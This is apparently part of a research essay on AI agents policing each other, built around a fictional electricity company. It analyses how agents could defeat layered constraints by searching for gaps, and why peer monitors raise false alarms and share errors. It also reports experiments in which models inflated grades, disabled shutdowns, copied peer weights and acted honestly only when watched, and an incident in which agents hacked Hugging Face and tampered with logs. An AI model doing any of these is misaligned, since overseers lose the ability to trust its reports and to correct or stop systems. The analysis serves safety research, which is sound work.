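If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past every constraint, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. It makes no difference whether one agent tries 100,000 times or 100,000 agents try once each. If a shared cause has a 1 percent chance of defeating all the constraints at once, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one success reaches about 63 percent after only 100 attempts.

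If the shared cause is instead a permanent defect, there is a 1 percent chance that the scheme has it, and 100 attempts raise the total risk only to about 1.1 percent. But a defective scheme lets violations through every time until somebody fixes it.

Enforcement can make it much harder for an agent to keep trying. If an agent is shut down after its first failed attempt, it gets only one try, and its chance of success stays at 1 in 100,000. An agent whose attempt is blocked but not reported can try again. Reliable reporting could therefore protect against a single persistent agent better than several extra barriers would, though it would help less against a very large number of agents that each try once.

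So far, the attempts have been random. An agent that searches for gaps can do far better, especially if it learns from its failures. Someone guessing the whole combination of a lock that has five dials with ten digits each faces 100,000 possibilities. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, that person needs at most 50 tries. The same can happen with layers if an agent can tell which one stopped it and if a gap, once found, stays open. The five layers then add to the agent's work instead of multiplying it.

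Developers can run a search like this unintentionally. *AI cure this fake person's fake cancer*, a forum post about testing AI in simulated worlds, warns that repeatedly testing and changing a system optimises it for human approval. If the electricity company keeps modifying an agent until none of the monitors object, it might end up with an agent that behaves well or one whose violations the monitors can't see.

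### Conflicts and loopholes among rules

Constraints written as rules can also contradict each other. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, allow a person to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the laws are too ambiguous to implement, and that they would contradict each other in many situations if they were defined with complete accuracy.

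The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules, because any two rules might conflict. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The electricity company might forbid its agents to use unregistered computers and also order the repair agent never to let work on a hospital's power supply stop. If a storm knocks out the registered computers, the agent has to break one of the rules. Its peers can then report it whatever it does, so a report is weak evidence that the agent is misaligned. The company could rank its rules, as Asimov did, but the agent's behavior would then depend heavily on how it interprets the top one.

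A loophole is the opposite problem, in which a harmful action breaks no rule. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote an example from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, whose *Thinking inside the box* discussed ways of controlling an AI that only answers questions. In the example, an AI has the reasonable-sounding moral premise that it is not a crime to painlessly kill a person who will die within a microsecond anyway, in order to gain some other good. People broadly agree on how long a microsecond is, but an AI that could redefine its own clock might count a thousand years as an instant.

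Adding enforcers doesn't help with a loophole if they all apply the same wording, because each will conclude that an action that exploits it is allowed. The loophole is a shared cause of failure, like the faulty log. An enforcer could object only if it understood what the rule was for and had permission to act on that understanding.

### Nested virtual worlds

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also discussed a literal form of stacking, in which an AI would live in a virtual world inside another, perhaps with more around them. If it broke out of the first, it would still be inside the second and could not directly affect the real world. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that the approach was not very promising.

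One likely reason is that people still have to observe the AI, as with Chalmers's sealed box, however many worlds surround it. Chalmers and Armstrong's group both warned that an AI with enough knowledge of human psychology might manipulate those people. If the same people control all the worlds, one successful manipulation could get the AI out of all of them at once. Keeping the AI unaware that humans exist would make manipulation less likely, but the AI could then do far fewer kinds of work. The worlds may also share a technical weakness if they all run on the same simulation software.

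Good behaviour inside the simulated worlds also would not show that the AI was safe to release. *AI cure this fake person's fake cancer* points out that the real world is very different from a stripped-down, controlled one. An AI might behave well only because nothing in the simulation was worth misbehaving for, and adding outer worlds would not reveal this.

### Constraints that only need to be costly

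Adding constraints may improve safety even if each new set of rules has a loophole, because the loopholes may become much harder to exploit. Critics often imagine a way around a proposed rule, then another each time a rule is added, which can make the whole effort look hopeless. But an AI that could carry out the first of these schemes might not manage the tenth. On this view, constraints only have to make a violation too difficult for existing systems, or give it enough drawbacks that those systems do something else.

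Some constraints work better together because each blocks a way around the other. A spending limit might not stop the repair agent from slowly building up resources over several years, and a one-month limit on its task might not stop it from buying a lot at once. Together, the limits prevent both. Finding a way around each rule separately therefore doesn't show that any single plan would get around them all.

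For a misaligned system, escape would also usually be a means to some other goal. If the electricity company had given its repair agent an easy way to request more computing power, the agent would have had less reason to rent the outside server.

This defence depends on how much the system stands to gain. An attempt with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success makes sense only if success is worth more than 100,000 times what the agent loses by trying. An agent that wants to complete this month's repairs has little to gain from attempting an escape at those odds, but one that wants as many repairs as possible, with no upper limit, could gain enough to justify the attempt. A limit on what the agent wants is an internal constraint, so in this respect the external constraints work best on systems whose goals are already fairly safe. The defence also requires the agent to care about what it loses by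 trying, and how large a penalty would have to be is a separate problem.

Tight limits can also make a system useless. An AI that cared only about the next minute would have little reason to plan an escape, but it would also be bad at planning repairs for the winter. Developers would need limits that block the steps required for an escape while still allowing ordinary work. Such limits are easier to find for a narrow job like paying invoices than for running a company.

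Finally, the constraints have to remain too hard for the systems to get past as their abilities grow. Sotala and Yampolskiy found a consensus among earlier writers that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones. The defence is compatible with that view if early systems are too weak to get past the constraints and people use the time to make later systems safer. It fails if abilities rise so quickly that adequate constraints become inadequate within months.

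## Whether AI systems can recognise each other's violations

Limits that penalise violations but don't prevent them work only if somebody notices the violation. At the electricity company, the buying agent noticed an invoice that matched no order. Other violations leave less evidence, and a peer has to pick them out from a huge number of ordinary actions.

### What a peer can see

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists records that a platform could keep to help detect violations, including the messages agents send each other, actions such as bids and payments, and what agents read from or write to shared memory. A peer might also read an agent's written reasoning, or put the same question to several agents and compare their answers.

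The simplest way to turn such records into an accusation is to compare an action with a written rule, as two agents did when they looked up the rented server in the company's register. A peer can also compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal for its job, or read the whole record and judge whether the agent is misbehaving. Idowu and colleagues want the response to depend on confidence. A weak suspicion would lead to closer watching, a stronger one to an audit, and only a well-supported one to a sanction.

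Some violations can't be detected from the record of a single run. If an agent deliberately works below its ability, its mediocre output may look just like an honest attempt. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) points out that a monitor would need to compare two runs, for example one in which the agent thinks it is being watched and one in which it doesn't. A model told to imagine the second run still did no better than chance.

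Other violations are visible only across many steps. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could predict that an agent's actions were heading towards harm. The models did worse when each step looked innocent. Some that missed the harm had judged the steps one at a time, and some had trusted a plan because it followed official-looking procedures.

Agents may also interfere with the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title, the agents also tried to tamper with logs. But in reasoning quoted from the investigation, at least one agent worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets, and it decided not to take part.

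### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose the electricity company's agents take a million actions, and 1 in 10,000 is a violation. A peer catches 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent actions. It flags 99 of the 100 violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent actions, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are real.

In general, if $v$ is the share of actions that are violations, $d$ the share of violations the peer catches, and $f$ the share of innocent actions it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

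$$\frac{vd}{vd + (1-v)f}.$$

When the violation rate $v$ is tiny, a peer's false-alarm rate $f$ matters far more than its detection rate $d$. If $f$ were about 99 times $v$, 99 percent of the peer's alarms would be false even if it caught every violation.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same numbers for a medical test, then applied the idea to software that detects intruders on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 innocent events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm, even if they had time to check each one.

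AI enforcers might be more patient, but they can also act on a false alarm immediately. In Ye and Steinhardt's crude scheme, a single report removes an agent, and a peer like this one would accuse about 101 innocent agents for every guilty one.

A second peer helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first peer's. Both would flag 98 of the 100 violations but only about 100 innocent actions, so about half of their joint alarms would be real. A third independent peer would raise that share to 99 percent. But a second peer that makes exactly the same errors as the first adds nothing, because it confirms every false alarm.

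Real peers probably fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models err together. If they err with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The table applies this formula to the company's million actions. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 on a different task, with models that made many more errors, so the two rows that use them are only illustrations.

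| Correlation between the two peers' errors | Violations both flag | Innocent actions both flag | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 98 | 298 | 24.8% |
| 0.26 (models from different families) | 98 | 2,674 | 3.5% |
| 0.36 (models from the same family) | 98 | 3,664 | 2.6% |
| 1 (identical) | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

When violations are rare, a second opinion is valuable only if it is almost completely independent of the first. A correlation of 0.02 halves the benefit.

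Many existing detectors are also much less accurate than the peers in this example. One in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) caught 63 percent of failed runs and wrongly flagged 10 percent of good ones. If 1 run in 100 fails, only 6 percent of its alarms are real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that raised about 12 false alarms for every real one when 2 percent of runs were attacks. When all the innocent runs were hard to tell from attacks, the share of its alarms that were real fell to about 4 percent. A detector tested only on easy cases may therefore perform worse in use.

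General-purpose models can raise many false alarms when they check other agents' work. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on runs by groups of agents, and the proprietary models raised false alarms on 43 to 86 percent of the runs in which nothing went wrong. A much smaller model trained for the task raised them on 2.4 percent, and it was also better at finding the step where a bad run went wrong. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but the result suggests that designers should train models to be enforcers rather than rely on their general ability.

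Making a peer more cautious about accusing others usually makes it miss more violations. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Asking the models to give evidence didn't always help, and for some kinds of misbehaviour it greatly increased false alarms, apparently because the models read too much into passages that were easy to quote.

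### Do different systems make different mistakes?

In the late 1970s, engineers proposed making software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the experiment mentioned earlier, which they reported in the 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

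Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mathematical mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Keeping the programmers apart could not prevent this. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all appeared in programs from both universities.

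Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Language models have even more in common than those students, since companies often train them on similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

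Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Some of this overlap may arise because certain wrong answers are especially plausible. Whatever the cause, two peers that make the same mistake will confirm each other's false alarms.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so their agreement says little about whether they think alike. If $c_{obs}$ is how much two models actually agree, and $c_{exp}$ is how much independent models of the same accuracy would agree, the measure is

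$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each possible answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 others had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. A peer may therefore be most lenient towards systems that share its blind spots. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though each was compared only with models from other developers.

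A scheme with many enforcers may therefore have fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would have done so less than once. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91 percent of the time.

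Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results on questions with clearer answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 91 percent. On 98 percent of the questions, at least one model was right.

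This last figure might be a reason to let any single peer raise the alarm, since one good enforcer would then be enough, but false alarms would also add up, just as wrongly blocked actions do when a company adds layers.

Most of these experiments tested models on exam-style questions, which are very different from invoices and server logs. But Yang found the same kind of overlap among judges of agents' actions, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to exams.

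Peers have an advantage over a system that checks itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models were more lenient about an action they had just taken than about the same action presented in a new conversation. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when it had just written the code. Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the effect by itself. Even a copy of the same model could therefore be a better enforcer than the original if it starts in a new conversation, though it would still share the original's other blind spots.

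### Judging a more capable system

Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong whenever their own answer was wrong.

An enforcer with the same weakness would make both kinds of error about a stronger peer. It might report the repair agent for an unusual but correct way of rerouting power, and approve a harmful one because it didn't recognise the problem. People could try to correct for its errors by checking a sample of its verdicts, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no such correction can more than halve the number of cases people need to check.

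The gap matters less when checking work is easier than doing it. The buying agent doesn't need to understand power networks to see that an invoice matches no order. A rule that the repair agent must always choose the safest schedule is much harder to enforce, because a peer would have to know nearly as much about repairs as the repair agent. Designers could favour rules that need only a simple check, although a capable system is more likely to find loopholes in them.

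Making all the peers more capable together might help. Goel and colleagues found that their mistakes would probably become more similar, but also fewer. Suppose two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time and share half of their errors, so both are wrong 10 percent of the time. If they improve until each is wrong 5 percent of the time but they share 80 percent of their errors, both are wrong only 4 percent of the time. The scheme would miss fewer mistakes overall, but comparing the models' answers would reveal a smaller share of the mistakes they still made.

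### Coordination or coincidence

If three of the company's agents all raise their bids for electricity on the same morning, they might have a secret agreement, or they might have read the same weather forecast. Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems for collusion is distinguishing coordination from correlation. Agents with similar training or information can behave alike without any agreement, and agents that do collude may not leave records of meetings as a human cartel might.

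To tell whether agents are coordinating, an enforcer needs to know how they would behave independently. In an established market it might have years of data, but in a new one it may have nothing to compare with. The problem is worse when the models are similar, because innocent agents are more likely to look coordinated and enforcers are more likely to agree on the same wrong explanation.

Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying events under different conditions, for instance with some of the messages between agents removed. If the three agents no longer raise their bids together, the messages probably mattered. If they still do, the weather forecast becomes a more likely explanation, but the agents might also have learned to coordinate without messages. Even proof of coordination wouldn't establish a violation, because the company wants its agents to cooperate on most things.

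### Which system is to blame?

A peer may correctly see that something has gone wrong but blame the wrong system. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected records of failures from 127 systems of several language-model agents. People marked the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent. Later work, including *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), still describes models as poor at this task when they are simply asked to do it.

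Most of these failures were unintentional, and some violations are much easier to trace. For example, if an agent's name is on the invoice for a rented server, it is easy to tell which agent rented it. But an agent that breaks a rule on purpose may also try to make someone else look responsible.

Sometimes it is unclear which agent is to blame. Suppose the company limits its agents' total spending to £1 million a day, and two agents spend £600,000 each. If an enforcer replays the day without one agent's spending, the total stays within the limit whichever agent it leaves out, so both seem to be to blame. If three agents spend £600,000 each, leaving out any one of them still puts the total over the limit, at £1.2 million, so by the same test none of them is to blame. The company could avoid this by giving each agent its own limit, but it can't divide every collective rule this way. Idowu and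 colleagues worry that without clear attribution, sanctions could become arbitrary.

### Varied models and random audits

One way to reduce shared errors is to use enforcers with different designs, training and developers, which may also make collusion harder. This seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models from five families to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly.

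Two models can accept the same false claim by chance as well as through shared weaknesses, so their accuracy matters as much as how different they are. A company that replaces a good enforcer with a less accurate one from another developer might be worse off.

Variety also costs money. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing several independent versions of a program used to multiply the cost by about the number of versions. Language models have made this much cheaper for ordinary programs, and people have started experimenting with it again. A company can rent models from several developers without building any itself, but it still has to pay for every enforcer to read the same records.

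Using different kinds of evidence may work better than using different models. In Yang's experiment, fixed rules and a language model made nearly independent errors. The company could similarly ask the outside firm whether the server exists, instead of asking another model to read the invoice.

A scheme could also test its enforcers for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the test can detect an error without anyone knowing which claim is false. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite, and it doubles the number of questions.

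Random audits can find such errors because they don't depend on a peer raising an alarm. They also make it harder for an agent to behave well only when it expects scrutiny. But thorough audits are expensive, and Idowu and colleagues warn that large systems could produce more records than auditors can handle. Some records may also be private when agents belong to different organisations.

Random audits are also inefficient for catching rare violations. If the company audited 10,000 of its million actions at random, it would expect to find one violation. Following up all 10,098 of the first peer's alarms would take about the same effort and find 99. Audits are more useful for discovering what the peers miss and for catching agents that break rules repeatedly. If the company audits 1 percent of actions, an agent that commits one violation a day has an even chance of being caught within about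 69 days. An agent that commits a single violation to escape has a 99 percent chance of avoiding an audit.

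## Whether AI systems report and stop each other

An agent may notice a violation and do nothing about it. At the electricity company, the forecasting agent had better evidence of the outside server than the buying agent did, but only the buying agent reported it. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the company also needs its agents to act on what they know.

### Why an agent might keep quiet

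An agent that reports a violation has to collect evidence and answer questions while its own work waits, and the accused agent may refuse to deal with it afterwards. Stopping the violation benefits everyone, including agents that did nothing. Self-interested agents will therefore enforce the rules less than the group would like, which economists call a free-rider problem.

Suppose each of the repair agent's eleven peers gains 1 point if the agent is stopped, but the peer that reports it loses 4 points. One report would give the group a net gain of 7 points, so somebody should report. But the reporter would have a net loss of 3 points, so if each agent cares only about its own score, all eleven stay silent.

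They might stay silent even if a report paid for itself. Let $b$ be what each agent gains when the violation stops, $c$ the cost of reporting, and $n$ the number of witnesses, with $b$ now larger than $c$. A lone witness would always report. With several, each would rather let another one do it, a situation that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If all the witnesses reason alike, each reports with some probability $p$ that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive. An agent that reports gets $b - c$. An agent that waits gets $b$ unless all the others stay silent too, so

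$$b - c = b\left(1 - (1-p)^{n-1}\right).$$

It follows that $(1-p)^{n-1} = c/b$, and the chance that nobody reports is

$$(1-p)^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If a witness loses half as much by reporting as it gains from the report, two witnesses both stay silent 25 percent of the time, and eleven all stay silent 47 percent of the time. Extra witnesses make a report less likely, much as Sagan's extra guards might leave the work to each other. The company could avoid this by making one agent responsible for each kind of violation, but it would then depend on that agent.

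In 1986, Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments inspired Hall's society of AIs, suggested a different remedy, which was to punish those who fail to punish others. He called this kind of rule a metanorm. The company's agents applied one when they sanctioned the forecasting agent for its silence. If a reporter loses 3 points, as in the earlier case, and the group catches half of all silent witnesses, the fine must exceed 6 points to make silence the worse choice.

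But somebody has to catch and fine the silent witnesses, which also takes effort. An agent could report every violation it sees and leave this second job to others. A further rule could punish agents that do so, but then somebody would have to enforce that rule too. This regress matters less if the second job takes little effort. Once a violation is known, the company may be able to tell quite easily from its logs which agents had evidence of it. If every witness stays silent, though, nobody learns that there was anything to report. A metanorm therefore works best when some violations are discovered in another way, such as through random audits.

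Metanorms can also work against enforcement. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of people, uses the word for any informal rule about how to enforce norms. These rules vary a lot between societies, which suggests that people learn them from those around them. Some groups of people punish informers, and a group of AI agents might learn to do the same. Idowu and colleagues warn that colluding agents may learn to identify and punish those that defect. An agent could reasonably turn down a single reward for reporting if it expects to be excluded from profitable deals for years afterward.

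### Bounties and false reports

A bounty gives the reporter a private gain that can offset what it loses by reporting. Brin proposes rewarding reporters with memory or processing power. Idowu and colleagues describe a reward pool from which an agent collects a bounty if it flags a peer's suspicious behaviour and an automated or human overseer confirms the report. They also consider leniency for agents that confess to their own collusion. They note that American experience in financial regulation suggests paying human informants a share of the fines can greatly increase the number of good tips.

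Bounties also reward guessing. Suppose that a confirmed report earns $B$, a rejected one costs a fine of $L$, and preparing either costs $c$. If an agent thinks the overseer will confirm its report with probability $q$, it gains by filing whenever $qB - (1-q)L > c$, or

$$q > \frac{L + c}{B + L}.$$

With a bounty of 10 points, a cost of 1 point and no fine, an agent should file any report that has more than a 10 percent chance of success, so most reports could be wrong. A fine of 30 points raises the threshold to 77.5 percent, but it also deters an agent that is 70 percent sure of a serious violation from reporting it.

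One compromise is to accept doubtful reports without a fine but respond to them only mildly, such as with closer monitoring. Idowu and colleagues point out that whistleblowers need not be perfectly accurate to deter collusion, because even uncertain reports make detection seem more likely. But somebody still has to check the reports, and Idowu and colleagues worry that false ones could overwhelm the system. An AI agent may also offer only a summary or a probability, which is much harder to verify than the emails or documents a human informant can hand over.

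Some false reports would be deliberate. If the company suspends an agent as soon as anyone accuses it, and a rival earns 50 points from its absence, a 30-point fine for false reporting will not stop the rival from lying. Delaying the sanction until somebody has verified the report, as *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, removes most of the gain from lying, but it also gives a real violator more time to act.

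Two agents could stage violations, take turns reporting each other, and share the earnings. They would profit whenever the bounty exceeds the sanction plus the cost of the report. Idowu and colleagues raise this problem for leniency rewards and conclude that whistleblowing must not become the most profitable activity in the system.

Even an honest agent may neglect its main job if it also has to report on its peers. An agent that spends its time searching its peers' invoices for violations will buy electricity less well. Idowu and colleagues therefore consider dedicated whistleblowers, which observe the other agents without competing with them, or disturb the environment to see whether suspicious coordination persists. These whistleblowers have no other work to neglect and no rivals to frame. But rewarding them only for detections still encourages them to report too many violations, and a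 company that relies on them has partly returned to using a separate monitor, which itself needs monitoring.

Bounties don't help if an agent doesn't know that it has seen a violation. Idowu and colleagues note that agents might learn to collude without any internal state that corresponds to knowing they are colluding, and such agents would have nothing to confess or report.

### What models do when an honest report means shutdown

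The calculations so far assume that an agent acts to earn points. Language models may have other reasons to enforce a rule or not, and experiments suggest that some avoid enforcing one when doing so would have severe consequences for a peer.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model played a "critic" at a fictional AI company. The critic had an ordinary job to do, but doing it faithfully would lead to the shutdown of another model or the loss of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Nobody asked the critic to protect its peer. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, describes the six scenarios:

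| The critic's job | Result of doing it faithfully | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's financial results from A to C | The peer gets a C, which triggers shutdown | Giving a better grade |
| Mark 20 of the peer's answers | The peer fails and the company retires it | Inflating the score |
| Do the same marking, with access to the shutdown settings | The peer fails and shuts down | Disabling the shutdown |
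| Do the same marking, with or without monitoring, and shut the peer down if it fails | The critic shuts the peer down | Behaving honestly only under monitoring |
| Move recent files off a server before it closes | The peer's weights stay behind, because they are too old | Moving the weights anyway |
| Delete files from a server to free space | The peer's weights disappear | Saving them elsewhere |

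The critic also received a history of how well it had worked with the peer. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. Some critics found this history only in a company file, some also had it in their instructions, and some had only a summary of it in their memory. Potter and colleagues considered the memory version closest to real use.

All eight models protected peers to some degree, and more so when the peers had cooperated with them. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 percent. These are the highest rates for particular models and scenarios, so they don't show how often a typical model would protect a typical peer.

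Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused work that would shut down its peer, called the shutdown unethical, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* counts such refusals separately from deception. The difference matters for enforcement because staff who receive a refusal know they need another enforcer, but an inflated score may lead them to think the peer is fine.

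Potter and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. Marking errors alone should not explain the inflated scores, because the published rates for misleading answers are differences from a baseline. Critics could also have been overzealous about a goal in their instructions. Google DeepMind researchers had found that earlier cases of models scheming to preserve themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and nearly disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language. The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in two tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too.

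The replication also found that, for five of the models, a better relationship with the peer led to more protection in most scenarios. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they repeated their own Gemini 3 Flash tests with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed something. The replication's sample was large enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. In both studies, an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, extracted many of the scores and could have made mistakes.

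The critics usually seem to have understood what they were doing. The replication sorted Kimi K2.5's written reasoning by whether the model had noticed a conflict with its instructions. In 99 percent of the runs in which it protected a peer, the model noticed the conflict and gave a justification for going ahead, so better detection would not stop a critic like this.

Not every model behaves this way. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang reports a smaller experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Faced with a shutdown decision, some models found ways around it, some refused on ethical grounds, and some complied fully. Models also protected themselves much more often when they knew about a peer. The rate rose from 1 to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Under mutual enforcement every system has peers,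 so the condition that raised these rates would always be present.

The scenarios have a large gap as a test of mutual enforcement, because none of the peers had broken a safety rule. They had performed badly or become obsolete, and even the "bad" peers were only uncooperative. A model that is reluctant to shut down a weak peer might still report one that had copied itself to an outside server. Shutdown is also an extreme penalty, and the critics knew that it would follow. They might have graded more honestly if the penalty had been milder, such as a week without spending rights.

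### Solidarity or reluctance to do harm?

Song told Kahn that the team does not know what caused these results. According to Kahn, the paper lists several possible explanations: role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an idea of harm that safety training made too broad, and perhaps a genuine drive to preserve other models.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* tested the solidarity explanation by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, while keeping the history of cooperation the same. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. This seems to be the best evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs. The result fits better with an overly broad idea of harm, which would make a model reluctant to hurt any colleague. The test used only the version with the memory summary,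 and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two rates are equal.

A critic that protects everyone equally is still a poor enforcer, but the cause of the protection affects which remedies might work. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) discusses TRUST, a system that analyses democratic debate using several models, some of which supervise others. The paper proposes removing the models' identities from everything a supervisor reads, including the fact-checker's output. This should help if the supervisor favours certain models. If it is reluctant to harm any colleague, hiding the name will do less than hiding their shared history, because that history raised the rates in the experiments.

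Hiding that history conflicts with designs like Hall's, which depend on AIs remembering who cooperated, but a long record of good cooperation is what made critics lenient. The company could let its agents use such records when choosing trading partners, but give the evidence of a suspected violation to an agent that has never worked with the accused. It could also ask that agent only whether the server is on the register, without saying what will happen to the repair agent, although in a group of twelve the enforcer might guess anyway.

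More capable models may protect peers less. The replication tested five Qwen3.5 models, the largest about 200 times the size of the smallest, and found that peer protection generally declined with size, though not steadily. Extra time to reason had no consistent effect. It made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less.

Training might change only the form of protective behaviour, not how often it occurs. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, after each of three training stages. The rates of four kinds of protective behaviour added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percent. Copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, but behaving honestly only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. A company that tested only for copied weights would think that training had solved most of the problem.

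### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents had the chance to report each other during an OpenAI cybersecurity benchmark that wasn't designed to study enforcement. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90 percent took part.

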